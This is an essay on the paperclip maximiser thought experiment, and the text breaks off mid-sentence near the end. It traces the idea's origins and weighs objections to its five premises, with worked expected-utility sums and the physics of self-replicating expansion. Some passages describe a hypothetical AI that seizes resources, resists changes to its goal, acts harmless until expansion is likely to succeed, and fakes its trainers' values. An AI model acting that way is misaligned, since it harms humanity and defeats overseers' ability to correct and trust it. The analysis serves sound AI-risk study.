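# The paperclip maximiser: a thought experiment about runaway expansion, and whether calling it absurd is a good argument

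## What the paperclip maximiser is and where the idea came from

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence, far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky both used the example in 2003, and writers on AI have used it since then to explain how a machine could destroy humanity without malice.

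LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, tells the whole story briefly in its encyclopedia entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*. In earlier versions of the entry, the machine starts with roughly human abilities and collects paperclips, earns money to buy them or begins to make its own. Because a more intelligent machine would make more paperclips, it then works on its own intelligence, and each improvement helps with the next. It finds better techniques and more raw material. In the end, as Bostrom wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), it converts "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. People die along the way because the machine uses up what they need to live.

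### The basic terms

A *superintelligence* is an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields, so a superintelligence would be good at persuading people as well as at engineering. His definition excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community, which achieve more than any single person but are not unified enough to count as one intellect.

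A *utility function* is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, a brief technical definition, makes the number proportional to how many paperclips exist multiplied by how many seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If paperclip 1 lasts t₁ seconds, paperclip 2 lasts t₂ seconds and so on, then

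U = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …

A thousand paperclips that each last a year score the same as one paperclip that lasts a thousand years. The total has no upper limit, and human life does not count towards or against it.

A *maximiser* is an agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, with no point at which it has enough. To find the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. Suppose that one plan is certain to yield a million paperclips and another has a 1% chance of yielding a billion and otherwise yields none. If all the paperclips last equally long, the second plan is worth ten million on average, and the maximiser takes it. Yudkowsky allows that a real agent might have limited computing power and never think of the best plan. It still counts as a maximiser if, of any two actions whose consequences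 it has worked out, it takes the one that it expects to lead to more paperclips. (Whether a target of, say, ten paperclips would tame such a machine is a separate matter.)

Yudkowsky gives a plainer account in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a podcast transcript that his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put online. He tells Harris that a paperclip maximiser only needs to work out repeatedly which action leads to the most paperclips, and then take it. Both steps depend on questions of fact, so the machine doesn't need to feel hatred or think that paperclips are good.

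An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. The paperclip story ends in extinction. Bostrom also described a subtler failure that could happen without any deaths. In it, a superintelligence creates a world that people today might call desirable, but that turns out to lack things essential to human flourishing, with no way to get them back.

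### From Minsky's theorem to Bostrom's paperclips

The idea behind the story is older than the paperclip version. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, once suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might take over all the resources of the Earth to build more powerful computers for the job. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig reported the suggestion in the 2003 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The Alignment Forum's *riemann hypothesis catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, and in its version the machine uses up the whole solar system.

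Yudkowsky had already discussed the Riemann case in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which Bostrom cites in his own paper, so both men probably knew the example before either wrote about paperclips. The paperclip version changed the goal to one with no value to anybody, a planet's worth of paperclips. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is worth having, and that case is horrifying because of what is sacrificed to get it.

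Other parts of the story are older. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early worries about intelligent machines, starts with the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and finds that the ideas developed gradually as people passed them on. The closest in spirit to the paperclip maximiser came from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1970 that if machines replaced people, their society might continue in a complex and interesting way and still be pointless, because nobody would be there to be interested.

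The earliest known mention of the paperclip example in a public, dated text is in a message that Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. He wrote that he would be less disturbed by hostile AIs if he expected them to have any of the qualities under discussion apart from "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not explain the example or present it as new.

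Bostrom presented his paper that summer at a conference in Baden-Baden, which ran from 28 July to 2 August. The paper, which he called a cartoonish sketch, fills six pages of the proceedings and uses the paperclip example twice. The first time, Bostrom is arguing that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. He says it seems perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have one completely arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and to resist with all its might any attempt to alter it. The example returns some pages later, among the ways a project could fail. A well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the superintelligence could then turn the Earth into a paperclip factory.

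That second passage is only two sentences long. Bostrom still recommended building superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible. He expected somebody would develop it sooner or later if it was feasible at all, and he thought it could help against other dangers, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war.

### Who thought of it first

When Harris asked whether the thought experiment came from Bostrom, Yudkowsky answered that as far as he knew it was his own, but that "it could still be Bostrom". In the MIRI transcript, he explained that somebody had searched the mailing list's archives for him, and that if the idea began on that list, he was the first to say "paperclips". In February 2023 he offered $200 for an earlier message he remembered writing, about an AI that escapes control and ends up making tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. No one seems to have claimed the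 money. LessWrong's editors first credited Bostrom in their entry, then conversations between the two men around 2003, and finally Yudkowsky's mailing-list post.

The dates don't establish for certain who thought of the idea first. Yudkowsky's message came more than four months before the conference, and archived copies of Bostrom's home page show that the paper went online between 29 July and 5 August. But scholars write conference papers well before they deliver them, and Bostrom may have had a draft by March. He cited Yudkowsky twice in the paper, on other points, and credited nobody with the paperclip example.

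The mailing list's archive is also incomplete, because subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. lukeprog wrote that the private period ended in 1998, but after a reader pointed to public posts from 1996 and 1997, he conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. An older message could exist, or the idea could have come up in a conversation that nobody wrote down. Yudkowsky made the first dated mention of the idea, and Bostrom published the first account of it. We don't know which of them had the idea first, or whether they had it independently.

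### A wrong goal or an accidental one

Priority would be a footnote if the two men had not drawn different lessons from the example.

Bostrom is usually read as saying that the fault lies with the people who give the machine the wrong goal, which it then carries out. AI researchers call this an outer alignment failure. Bostrom warned that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, because we might get it. Many retellings follow this reading, often with a factory whose AI has orders to make paperclips. In *Let's make paperclips!*, for example, the computer scientist Venkat Arun presents the story as one about "poorly specified artificial intelligence".

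Yudkowsky says he meant something else. He told Harris that he had been answering someone who thought humans should not constrain minds smarter than themselves, because whatever such minds created would be very worthwhile. His reply, as he recalled it in the MIRI transcript, was that the AI might end up with a "randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happens to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip. In this version, nobody asks the machine for paperclips. Its builders try to give it a sensible goal, but it ends up with a different one that nobody chose, which researchers call an inner alignment failure. The shapes are tiny because a maximiser can make more of them from each gram of matter.

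He called the factory version a distortion. He argued that the first general AI will come from a research laboratory, and that the people there "are not dumb enough" to tell it to make paperclips. He feared instead that it is technically difficult to give a machine any particular goal and ensure that it keeps it. LessWrong's editors have since renamed their entry "squiggle maximizer" so that readers don't think of literal paperclips.

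The evidence that Yudkowsky had this in mind in 2003 is mostly his own later testimony. In his March message, he doesn't mention molecules or explain how the machine got its goal. LessWrong's editors first stated the "originally intended lesson" as fact, then reworded the note to say that Yudkowsky has since stated it. Bostrom's text is broader than the retellings, and he never wrote that anyone asked for paperclips. A big mistake in designing a goal system could be a badly worded instruction, but it could equally be a technical error that leaves the machine with a goal nobody intended.

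The two accounts call for different remedies. If the danger is a bad instruction, people can think harder about what to ask for, but even a perfect instruction does not help if the machine ends up with a different goal from the one people asked for. The objection that "nobody would be stupid enough to ask for that" therefore applies only to the factory version, as Yudkowsky himself points out.

### Why paperclips

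LessWrong contributors explain that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine, and because the goal carries little apparent danger or emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning a war. They also list variants with nobler goals. A machine that must eliminate cancer could succeed by vaporising every human being, and one that must increase the number of smiles could fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Health and happiness are worth something, so readers of those variants may start arguing about the goal, whereas paperclips give them no such value to argue about. In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky uses paperclips to stand for whatever is worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective", however long one examines it.

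The story sounds silly because the goal is so trivial, but not everyone objects to the same part of it. Yudkowsky told Harris that people who respect intelligence wonder why something so smart would just make paperclips. People who think of computers as lifeless things that do what they are told readily accept the paperclips, but have trouble with the idea that a machine could become so powerful. An exchange on another mailing list, SL4, shows the first reaction. In February 2004, Keith Henson suggested that a machine which began to think about what paperclips are for might switch to plastic, branch out into report covers and end up making magnetic media. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, answered, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson was describing a machine with the goal of holding paper together, which a paperclip maximiser does not have.

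Bostrom saw no good reason to treat as negligible the chance that superintelligence would arrive within the lifetime of some people then alive. He added that the consequences would be so enormous that the possibility deserved serious consideration even if one thought superintelligence had only a small probability of arriving soon. He gave no probability for the paperclip scenario itself. Good had made much the same argument about superintelligence in 1970, as lukeprog records.

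The thought experiment raises the questions of whether its reasoning holds all the way from a harmless goal to a ruined planet and beyond, and whether calling it absurd is a good reason to dismiss it.

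## Why a harmless goal could lead to unlimited expansion

The reasoning behind the paperclip story comes down to five premises:

1. A superintelligence could have any final goal, even one as arbitrary as making paperclips.
2. It acts as a maximiser of that goal.
3. More matter, energy and security raise the number of paperclips it can expect, so it seeks them.
4. Nothing in its goal protects humans.
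5. Nobody can stop it.

If all five are true, the machine ranks its plans by expected paperclips, and the plans that secure more matter and energy rank highest. Farms, cities and human bodies contain both. The goal gives the machine no reason to spare them, and nobody can stop it from taking them. It also has no reason to stop at the Earth, because asteroids are raw material too.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. However, several of the best-known objections apply only to the wider claim that powerful machines with all sorts of goals would behave in the same way, not to the paperclip machine itself.

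### Could a superintelligence want only paperclips?

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) connects it with David Hume's view that reason is the slave of passion, meaning that reasoning shows an agent how to get what it wants but not what to want. A superintelligence that thought hard about paperclips would therefore find better ways to make them rather than discover that they are pointless.

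In the paperclip argument, the machine seeks resources only because they help it make paperclips. The argument doesn't assume that the machine enjoys power, so it doesn't rely on the psychology that Steven Pinker describes in his objection to fears of a takeover. Pinker, a psychologist, agrees that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", but concludes that such fears project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. The passage appears in *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

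Müller and Cannon raised a more technical objection in 2021, arguing that the case for AI risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out their case and answers it. According to Müller and Cannon, the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, which matches or exceeds ours in every relevant ability. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever one is trying to achieve. They argue that a machine with general intelligence would also be better than us at ethics, so it would work out that killing everyone for the sake of paperclips is wrong and change its goal.

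Häggström, a mathematician, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. The machine could reflect on its goal, but it would judge any alternative, such as preserving ecosystems, by how many paperclips would result. Keeping its current goal would nearly always produce more. The machine could also understand ethics perfectly well. It might agree that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments and do it anyway, because it cares only about paperclips.

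He allows for an exception. Suppose a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return. The maximiser would rewrite its goal because doing so would leave more paperclips in existence than refusing.

Häggström's larger concession is that the machine would give up its paperclip goal if three contested philosophical claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He admits that his defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal. He is sceptical of the three claims but gives them some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe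 from AI in the next hundred years at roughly 10%. Even if all three claims are true, people might not be safe. If objective morality requires as much pleasure as possible, the machine might replace our brains with something that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

So the first premise is fairly well supported, but it is only that the combination is possible. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that a machine trained for a particular task may be more likely to have that task as its goal than any other goal.

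### A million paperclips and a risky plan

Suppose that the machine has already made a million paperclips. It could stop there, or it could try to seize all the iron in the Earth, which at a gram per paperclip would make very roughly 10²⁷ of them. If the attempt fails, people switch the machine off and melt down everything it has made. Let p be the probability of success, and suppose that all paperclips last equally long. The expected numbers are:

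Stop: 10⁶

Expand: p × 10²⁷

Expansion is better whenever p is greater than 10⁶ ÷ 10²⁷, or 10⁻²¹. That is one chance in a billion trillion.

This doesn't make the machine reckless, because it compares every plan it can think of, not just these two. If an attempt today has a 1% chance of success, it yields an expected 10²⁵ paperclips. If ten years of doing what its owners expect would raise the chance to 90%, waiting yields an expected 9 × 10²⁶, or ninety times as many. The number of paperclips lost to the delay is very small by comparison. A maximiser that intends to take everything may therefore look harmless for a long time.

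The sums come out this way because utility rises in step with the number of paperclips. Suppose instead that the utility of n paperclips is

U = n ÷ (n + 1,000,000)

This number rises with every paperclip but never reaches 1. Stopping at a million gives a utility of 0.5. A successful expansion gives almost 1 and a failed one gives 0, so the machine expands only if it has a better than even chance of success. *Superintelligence 12* mentions risk-averse preferences of this kind among the ways to discourage large investments. These preferences make the machine cautious, but it still expands once it is confident enough. And if it would keep its million paperclips even if the expansion failed, any chance of success is worth taking.

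### Ten paperclips and no more

Asking for fewer paperclips may not prevent unlimited expansion. Bostrom uses the term *infrastructure profusion* for an AI turning most of the available resources into infrastructure in pursuit of some goal, at our expense. This can happen even if the goal seems limited. A machine that only has to make ten paperclips can always do a little better by becoming more certain that there are ten.

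Suppose a machine's utility is 1 if exactly ten paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. It makes ten, counts them and calculates a 99.9999% chance that it has succeeded. The remaining one in a million covers errors such as a faulty camera or corrupted memory. Stopping now would give an expected utility of 0.999999. A second camera would cut the doubt to one in ten million and raise expected utility to 0.9999999. That gain is only 0.0000009, but nothing in the goal counts against buying the camera. Each further check gains a tenth as much as the one before. The gains can't total more than one in a million, but none is zero, so the machine never has a reason to stop. After the simple checks, it moves on to better sensors, more computers to rule out stranger errors, and defences against anyone who might take a paperclip.

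A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any outcome above a set level instead of seeking the best one. If the machine accepts any plan with at least a 99% chance of producing ten paperclips, it can make ten, count them once and switch itself off. The argument then fails at its second premise, because the machine has no incentive to expand.

A satisficer isn't necessarily safe. Covering the planet with cameras also gives at least a 99% chance of ten paperclips, and nothing in the machine's goal favours the modest plan. Its choice depends largely on which plans it considers first. A satisficer with a very high target, such as 10²⁷ paperclips or a 99.9999999999% chance of ten, may have to expand just as a maximiser would. Building a maximiser to do the work might also meet a satisficer's target.

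A penalty for side effects can also break the argument. Suppose the ten-paperclip machine loses 0.00000001 of utility each time it checks. The first check gains 0.0000009 and the second 0.00000009, so both are worth making. The third gains only 0.000000009, which is less than the penalty, so the machine stops after two. But the penalty must outweigh whatever the machine could gain by doing harm, and it must apply however the harm comes about. If the machine is penalised only for the energy it uses itself, it can avoid the penalty by persuading people to do the work or by building another machine to do it.

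One reader in the *Superintelligence* group thought it would be enough to tell the machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. The reader argued that a machine that couldn't understand the second half of this instruction wouldn't understand "make ten paperclips" either. That is a fair point about understanding, but as Bostrom replied to a similar objection, the machine may know exactly what people meant and still pursue only what its goal contains. Its builders would have to get the whole instruction into the goal, and "the world going on as usual" is much harder to define than "ten paperclips", because the world changes every day anyway and even ten paperclips alter it slightly.

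### Would anyone build a maximiser?

Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, accepts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that maximisers are dangerous. She gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they are probably at odds. She questions whether advanced AI systems will be maximisers at all.

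No physical machine can work out the best action in every situation, so real machines only approximate a maximiser, some much more closely than others. Grace imagines a range of devices for keeping a room at 68 degrees, from an ordinary thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to a system that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to control the temperature. A machine that follows a huge number of fixed rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north", might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to make it tidy. Grace sees no pressure on such a machine to become a maximiser.

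Grace also doubts that the market favours the far end of the range. Customers want results, but not a machine that causes damage whenever they describe the result slightly wrongly. Employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. But she thinks humans are already enough like maximisers to be alarming, and she presents her objections as gaps in the argument that somebody may be able to fill.

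*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the argument imagines a mind with one overriding goal, whereas evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function. It maintains that a truly intelligent AI would have to be similarly flexible. A reader in the *Superintelligence* group had already made a similar point, citing the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people settle for what is good enough. Another reader answered that human minds are messy because natural selection shaped them, and that someone who understood how to write a mind from scratch could give it a single utility function. That answer shows that a maximiser is possible, but not that anyone will build one. To predict whether anyone will, we need evidence about the systems people make, including tests of present AI models.

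### Why it would seek resources

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and survival. In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro called such tendencies "drives". *Instrumental succession* says that Bostrom restated them as instrumental values because critics felt that "drive" implied humanlike desires. Bostrom's list is self-preservation, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

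With paperclips, the arithmetic is simple. Say that a factory makes 1,000 paperclips a day, and that the machine can close it for ten days to build a second one just like it. Closing costs 10,000 paperclips, but output then doubles. Over H days the totals are:

Carry on: 1,000 × H

Build first: 2,000 × (H − 10)

Suppose a machine runs a factory that makes 1,000 paperclips a day, and it could stop production for 10 days to build a second factory with the same output. After 20 days, it would have made 20,000 paperclips either way. Over a year, building first yields 710,000 paperclips instead of 365,000, and the machine could make even more by building a third factory and a fourth. If only the next fortnight counts, it should just keep running its existing factory.

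Grace makes the same point about time. Someone who cares mostly about winning a timed chess game shouldn't leave the board to raise money for chess lessons. She notes that people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train machines with very long-term goals, although such goals could arise by accident. The paperclip maximiser has the longest possible horizon, because Yudkowsky's definition counts paperclips over the lifetime of the universe. With that goal and horizon, it is hard to deny that the machine would seek resources.

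The wider claim is much less secure. Gallow tests it by imagining a superintelligence called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. Each possible outcome gets a random number for how much Sia wants it. No outcome is favoured in advance, and knowing one outcome's number doesn't help us predict another's. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options, however useful one of them may look to us.

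Gallow finds three biases in the choices of Sia, an imagined AI with randomly chosen desires, when it has more than two options or makes several decisions in a row. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain outcome is worth a single random number, which may be very high or very low. An act with four equally likely outcomes is worth the average of four random numbers, which is usually middling, so it is less often the best option. The second bias is towards keeping its current desires, and the third is towards choices that allow more choices later. If Sia sees five prizes one at a time and can take only one, there is a four in five chance that it likes one of the later prizes best, so it will probably pass up the first.

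None of this amounts to a bias towards resources or survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Since roulette leads to more choices, a randomly motivated Sia is more likely to play. He also argues that something can be useful to have without being rational to seek. A billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he won't spend his life trying to get it. Similarly, a machine that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be delayed by stopping to gather resources. He concludes that the three biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

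One critic objected that Gallow's results about one-off decisions are irrelevant, because instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later. Gallow answered that he had started with the easy cases and then extended the results to sequences of decisions.

What seems to me the crux is lower down, in the random numbers.

In Gallow's model, Sia might rank a world with a million paperclips very high and a world with a million and one very low. A goal of producing as much as possible of something always ranks more of it above less, and if the product takes matter and energy to make, more matter and energy will help. Gallow's result therefore shows that we can't infer that a machine will seek resources merely from not knowing its goals, but it does not show that a paperclip maximiser would leave usable resources alone.

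*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts a means as convergent if an agent with a randomly generated utility function would be more likely than not to pursue it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) supports Gallow and argues that the case for dangerous machines needs more substantial assumptions, for example about how engineers design the system. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that such arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. This is easy for paperclips, because a plan promotes the goal if it raises the expected number of them, but not every goal involves something that can be counted.

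### Would it keep the goal?

A machine that lost its paperclip goal halfway through would not convert the planet. Häggström answered that the machine would avoid changing its goal because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal never fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has, because by the time it would fail, it no longer has that goal.

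In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic tested the idea with an example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day, doesn't press the button and never finishes. On the authors' view, she is never irrational. The critic replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows she won't get one. The authors answered that she can't fail at the goal while she still has it.

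The critic seems right about an agent that cares how the future turns out. The dispute has limited bearing on the paperclip argument, though, because Southan agrees that keeping a goal is usually rational and says that the paper doesn't predict what any agent will do. The paper also covers only whether agents should keep their goals, not whether they would seek resources.

Another participant separated two kinds of agent. Write V₀ for the agent's present goal, V₁, V₂ and so on for the goals that it has later, and s₁, s₂ and so on for the states of the world at those later times. The agent could try to maximise either of these:

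V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

An agent that uses the upper formula judges the whole future by its present goal, so it has a reason to protect that goal. An agent that uses the lower formula judges each moment by the goal it will have then, so it does best to give itself a goal that is very easy to achieve.

This second possibility leads to the objection that a superintelligent machine would reward itself and make nothing. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, illustrates it with a sliding-block puzzle. A program scores 100 points for putting the blocks in order and loses a point for every move, so if the shortest solution takes two moves, the best score is 98. If the program can alter its own scoring rule, it can set its score to infinity without moving a block, and then it has no reason to do anything. Menezes argues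 that designers can't prevent this, because a superintelligence will by definition get around any protection they invent.

One reply, given in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, is that an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will never choose an action that it foresees would alter that function. A machine that sets its score to infinity and sits still has done very badly if judged by the number of paperclips. Menezes's program rewrites its rule only because it compares the new score with the old one as if both measured the same thing.

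So the objection works against a machine whose goal is a high score, but not against one whose goal is paperclips. Engineers who train a machine with a reward signal might get either. Even the machine whose goal is a high score may not be harmless. If its total score keeps growing for as long as the signal lasts, it has a reason to guard its hardware and power supply. Menezes excludes from his argument machines that evolve by something like natural selection, since those that fail to persist die out. He also concludes that the better the designers protect the utility function, the longer the machine stays dangerous before it goes inert.

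### Why it would not spare people

A goal that mentions only paperclips leaves people out, so the fourth premise is true of the paperclip machine by stipulation. In a passage that Gallow quotes, Bostrom says such a machine might act against us because people could threaten its plans and certainly consist of useful matter. Gallow replies that people could also help with a machine's plans, and that an attempt to exterminate them might be very unpredictable. That gives the machine a good reason to leave people alone while it depends on them, but not once machines can do the same work with less matter.

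Real machines might not have goals that leave people out. Grace suspects that an AI trained on human values might learn something close to them. Yudkowsky has argued that leaving a single component out of human values, such as boredom, could make the future worthless. Grace compares such an omission to drawing a face without a nose, which a child drawing from memory might do but image generators that learn from many examples almost never do. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want, since its real goal could be almost anything.

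### Could anybody stop it?

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that we should at some stage expect machines to take control. Bostrom's version of the idea relies on an intelligence explosion, the accelerating self-improvement of the original paperclip story. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examines the model behind it. The rate at which intelligence I grows over time is the effort that goes into improvement, divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises with intelligence and resistance is a constant k, then

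dI/dt = (αI + β) ÷ k

Here αI is the machine's own contribution and β is the contribution of outsiders, such as a team of researchers. Intelligence then grows exponentially. But resistance might rise too, for instance because the machine makes the easy discoveries first. Writing γI + δ for the resistance gives

dI/dt = (αI + β) ÷ (γI + δ)

As I becomes large, the right-hand side approaches the constant α ÷ γ, so intelligence grows at a steady rate and does not explode.

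Benthall then considers prediction, which almost any plan requires. A machine can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its starting assumptions without evidence, which it has to get from the outside world. Benthall concedes that this argument is not decisive. A paperclip maximiser would be trying to get hardware and data anyway, so these limits would hold it back only while people controlled the supply. Steady growth would give people more time to react, but the machine could still far surpass them.

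Grace questions whether greater intelligence brings that much power. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence today can order drinks from across the oceans, thanks to what other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than any one person to outdo a whole society. Grace adds, however, that AI systems may well be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating with one another, and that they might take power in the long run. Her argument counts against a sudden takeover by a single, slightly superhuman machine, but it is weaker against a superintelligence or a large number of machines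 working together.

A standard remedy in economics for producers who harm others is to make them pay for the harm. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) applies this remedy to AI. In one example, two oil refineries that pay nothing for pollution each produce 100 million litres of fuel a day. When they have to pay $190 per ton of greenhouse gas, the more efficient one produces about 62.7 million litres a day and the other about 50.7 million, and their combined emissions fall by about 90%. Both still maximise profit, but producing more would no longer increase it.

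Ng and colleagues propose a kind of auction to decide whether the paperclip machine may expand. Suppose the machine values further expansion at 50 units, and two other agents value stopping it at 30 and 40. Stopping it is worth 70 in total, so the mechanism forbids the expansion. If the machine instead values expansion at 100, it can go ahead but has to pay 70, the others' combined loss. Ng and colleagues expect the machine to gain less and less from each extra paperclip, while the other agents value stopping it more and more.

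A paperclip maximiser in the usual sense values the last paperclip as much as the first, so only other agents can hold it back, and only while it can't outbid or overpower them. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that if one superintelligent agent dominates all the rest, production stops only when that agent wants it to, and that nobody can force a powerful AI outside a purpose-built market to take part in an auction. They also cite a theorem that if a group of learning agents never passes up a change that would benefit some of them and harm none, the most patient agent ends up as the dictator. A machine that values a paperclip in a billion years as much as one tomorrow is as patient as an agent can be.

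## How fast and how far such a machine could spread

Runaway expansion is growth whose products drive further growth, and it stops only at a physical limit or a stronger rival. It has two phases. While there is material nearby, machines that build copies of themselves multiply exponentially. Once they have used it up, they have to travel for more, and growth depends on how fast they can move.

### Doubling until the material runs out

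Suppose the machine starts with a 1 kg factory that can build a copy of itself, and that every copy does the same. After n doublings the factories weigh 2ⁿ kg. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁴ kg, so the number of doublings needed to match it is

n = log₂(6 × 10²⁴) ≈ 82

The total time depends on how long each doubling takes:

| Time per doubling | From 1 kg to the mass of the Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.4 days |
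| 1 day | 12 weeks |
| 1 month | 7 years |
| 1 year | 82 years |
| 5 years | 410 years |

The starting mass hardly matters, because a factory that weighs a tonne instead of a kilogram needs only ten fewer doublings. After 72 of the 82 doublings, the factories have still used less than a thousandth of the planet.

The shorter times in the table ignore energy. Taking the whole Earth apart against its own gravity requires about 2.2 × 10³² joules, and all the sunlight that falls on the planet would take some 40 million years to supply that much. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) estimate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would yield about 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, which is less than a tenth of the energy required. The Sun's entire output would supply enough in about a week. A machine that set out to use the whole planet would therefore need to collect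 energy in space first.

### When distance becomes the limit

Nachtrieb and Smith also calculate where exponential growth has to end. Humanity now uses about 633 exajoules of energy a year, and the Sun emits about 2 × 10¹³ times as much. At 3% growth a year, demand would match the Sun's output in roughly 1,000 years, and at 15% in roughly 200. Growth beyond that point would require energy from other stars.

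Suppose a machine already uses every star within a distance X. The number of stars rises with the cube of X, so if energy use is to keep growing at a rate r, the edge of the region has to move outwards at a speed of rX ÷ 3. It can't move faster than light, whose speed is c, so exponential growth must stop at the latest when

X = 3c ÷ r

A machine growing at 15% a year reaches this limit 20 light-years out. One that doubles every year has a rate r of about 0.69 and reaches it at 4.3 light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest star. Its exponential phase is over by the time it has used up the solar system.

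From then on, the occupied region is at best a sphere whose edge moves at some speed u. After a time t its volume is

V = (4π ÷ 3) × u³t³

A machine that spreads in all directions at a constant speed fills a sphere, so doubling the time multiplies the volume by eight. The volume added each year depends on the sphere's surface area, which shrinks relative to the volume as the sphere grows. The region therefore grows by 3% a year after a century, but by only 0.0003% a year after a million years. The formula also assumes that space isn't expanding. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) adds the expansion of the universe, which acts as a drag on anything slower than light because the galaxies ahead keep moving away.

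### From Mercury to other galaxies

The best-known calculation of what this second phase would require is in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). Armstrong and Sandberg, who both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, were studying why we see no aliens, and wanted to know whether a civilisation could send machines to every galaxy within reach. They used exploratory engineering, which means looking for designs that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build. They assumed that people can eventually copy anything that occurs in nature, and that they can automate any task they can do.

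The design starts with a self-replicating probe, often called a von Neumann probe. It carries a small machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and uses local material to build whatever it needs, including more probes. In 1980 the engineer Robert Freitas designed one whose replicating part weighed 500 tonnes and took 500 years to copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg treat that as an upper limit and look to biology for something smaller. An acorn can weigh as little as a gram, and it builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. They settle on 30 grams for their replicator, including the AI and the manipulator arms. This is a very bold figure, nearly 17 million times lighter than Freitas's replicator, and the low resource requirements of the later steps depend largely on it.

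Next comes the energy supply. Armstrong and Sandberg begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that dig up the planet, make mirrors and other solar collectors from it, and fling them into orbit around the Sun. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, so the digging speeds up. The calculation assumes that:

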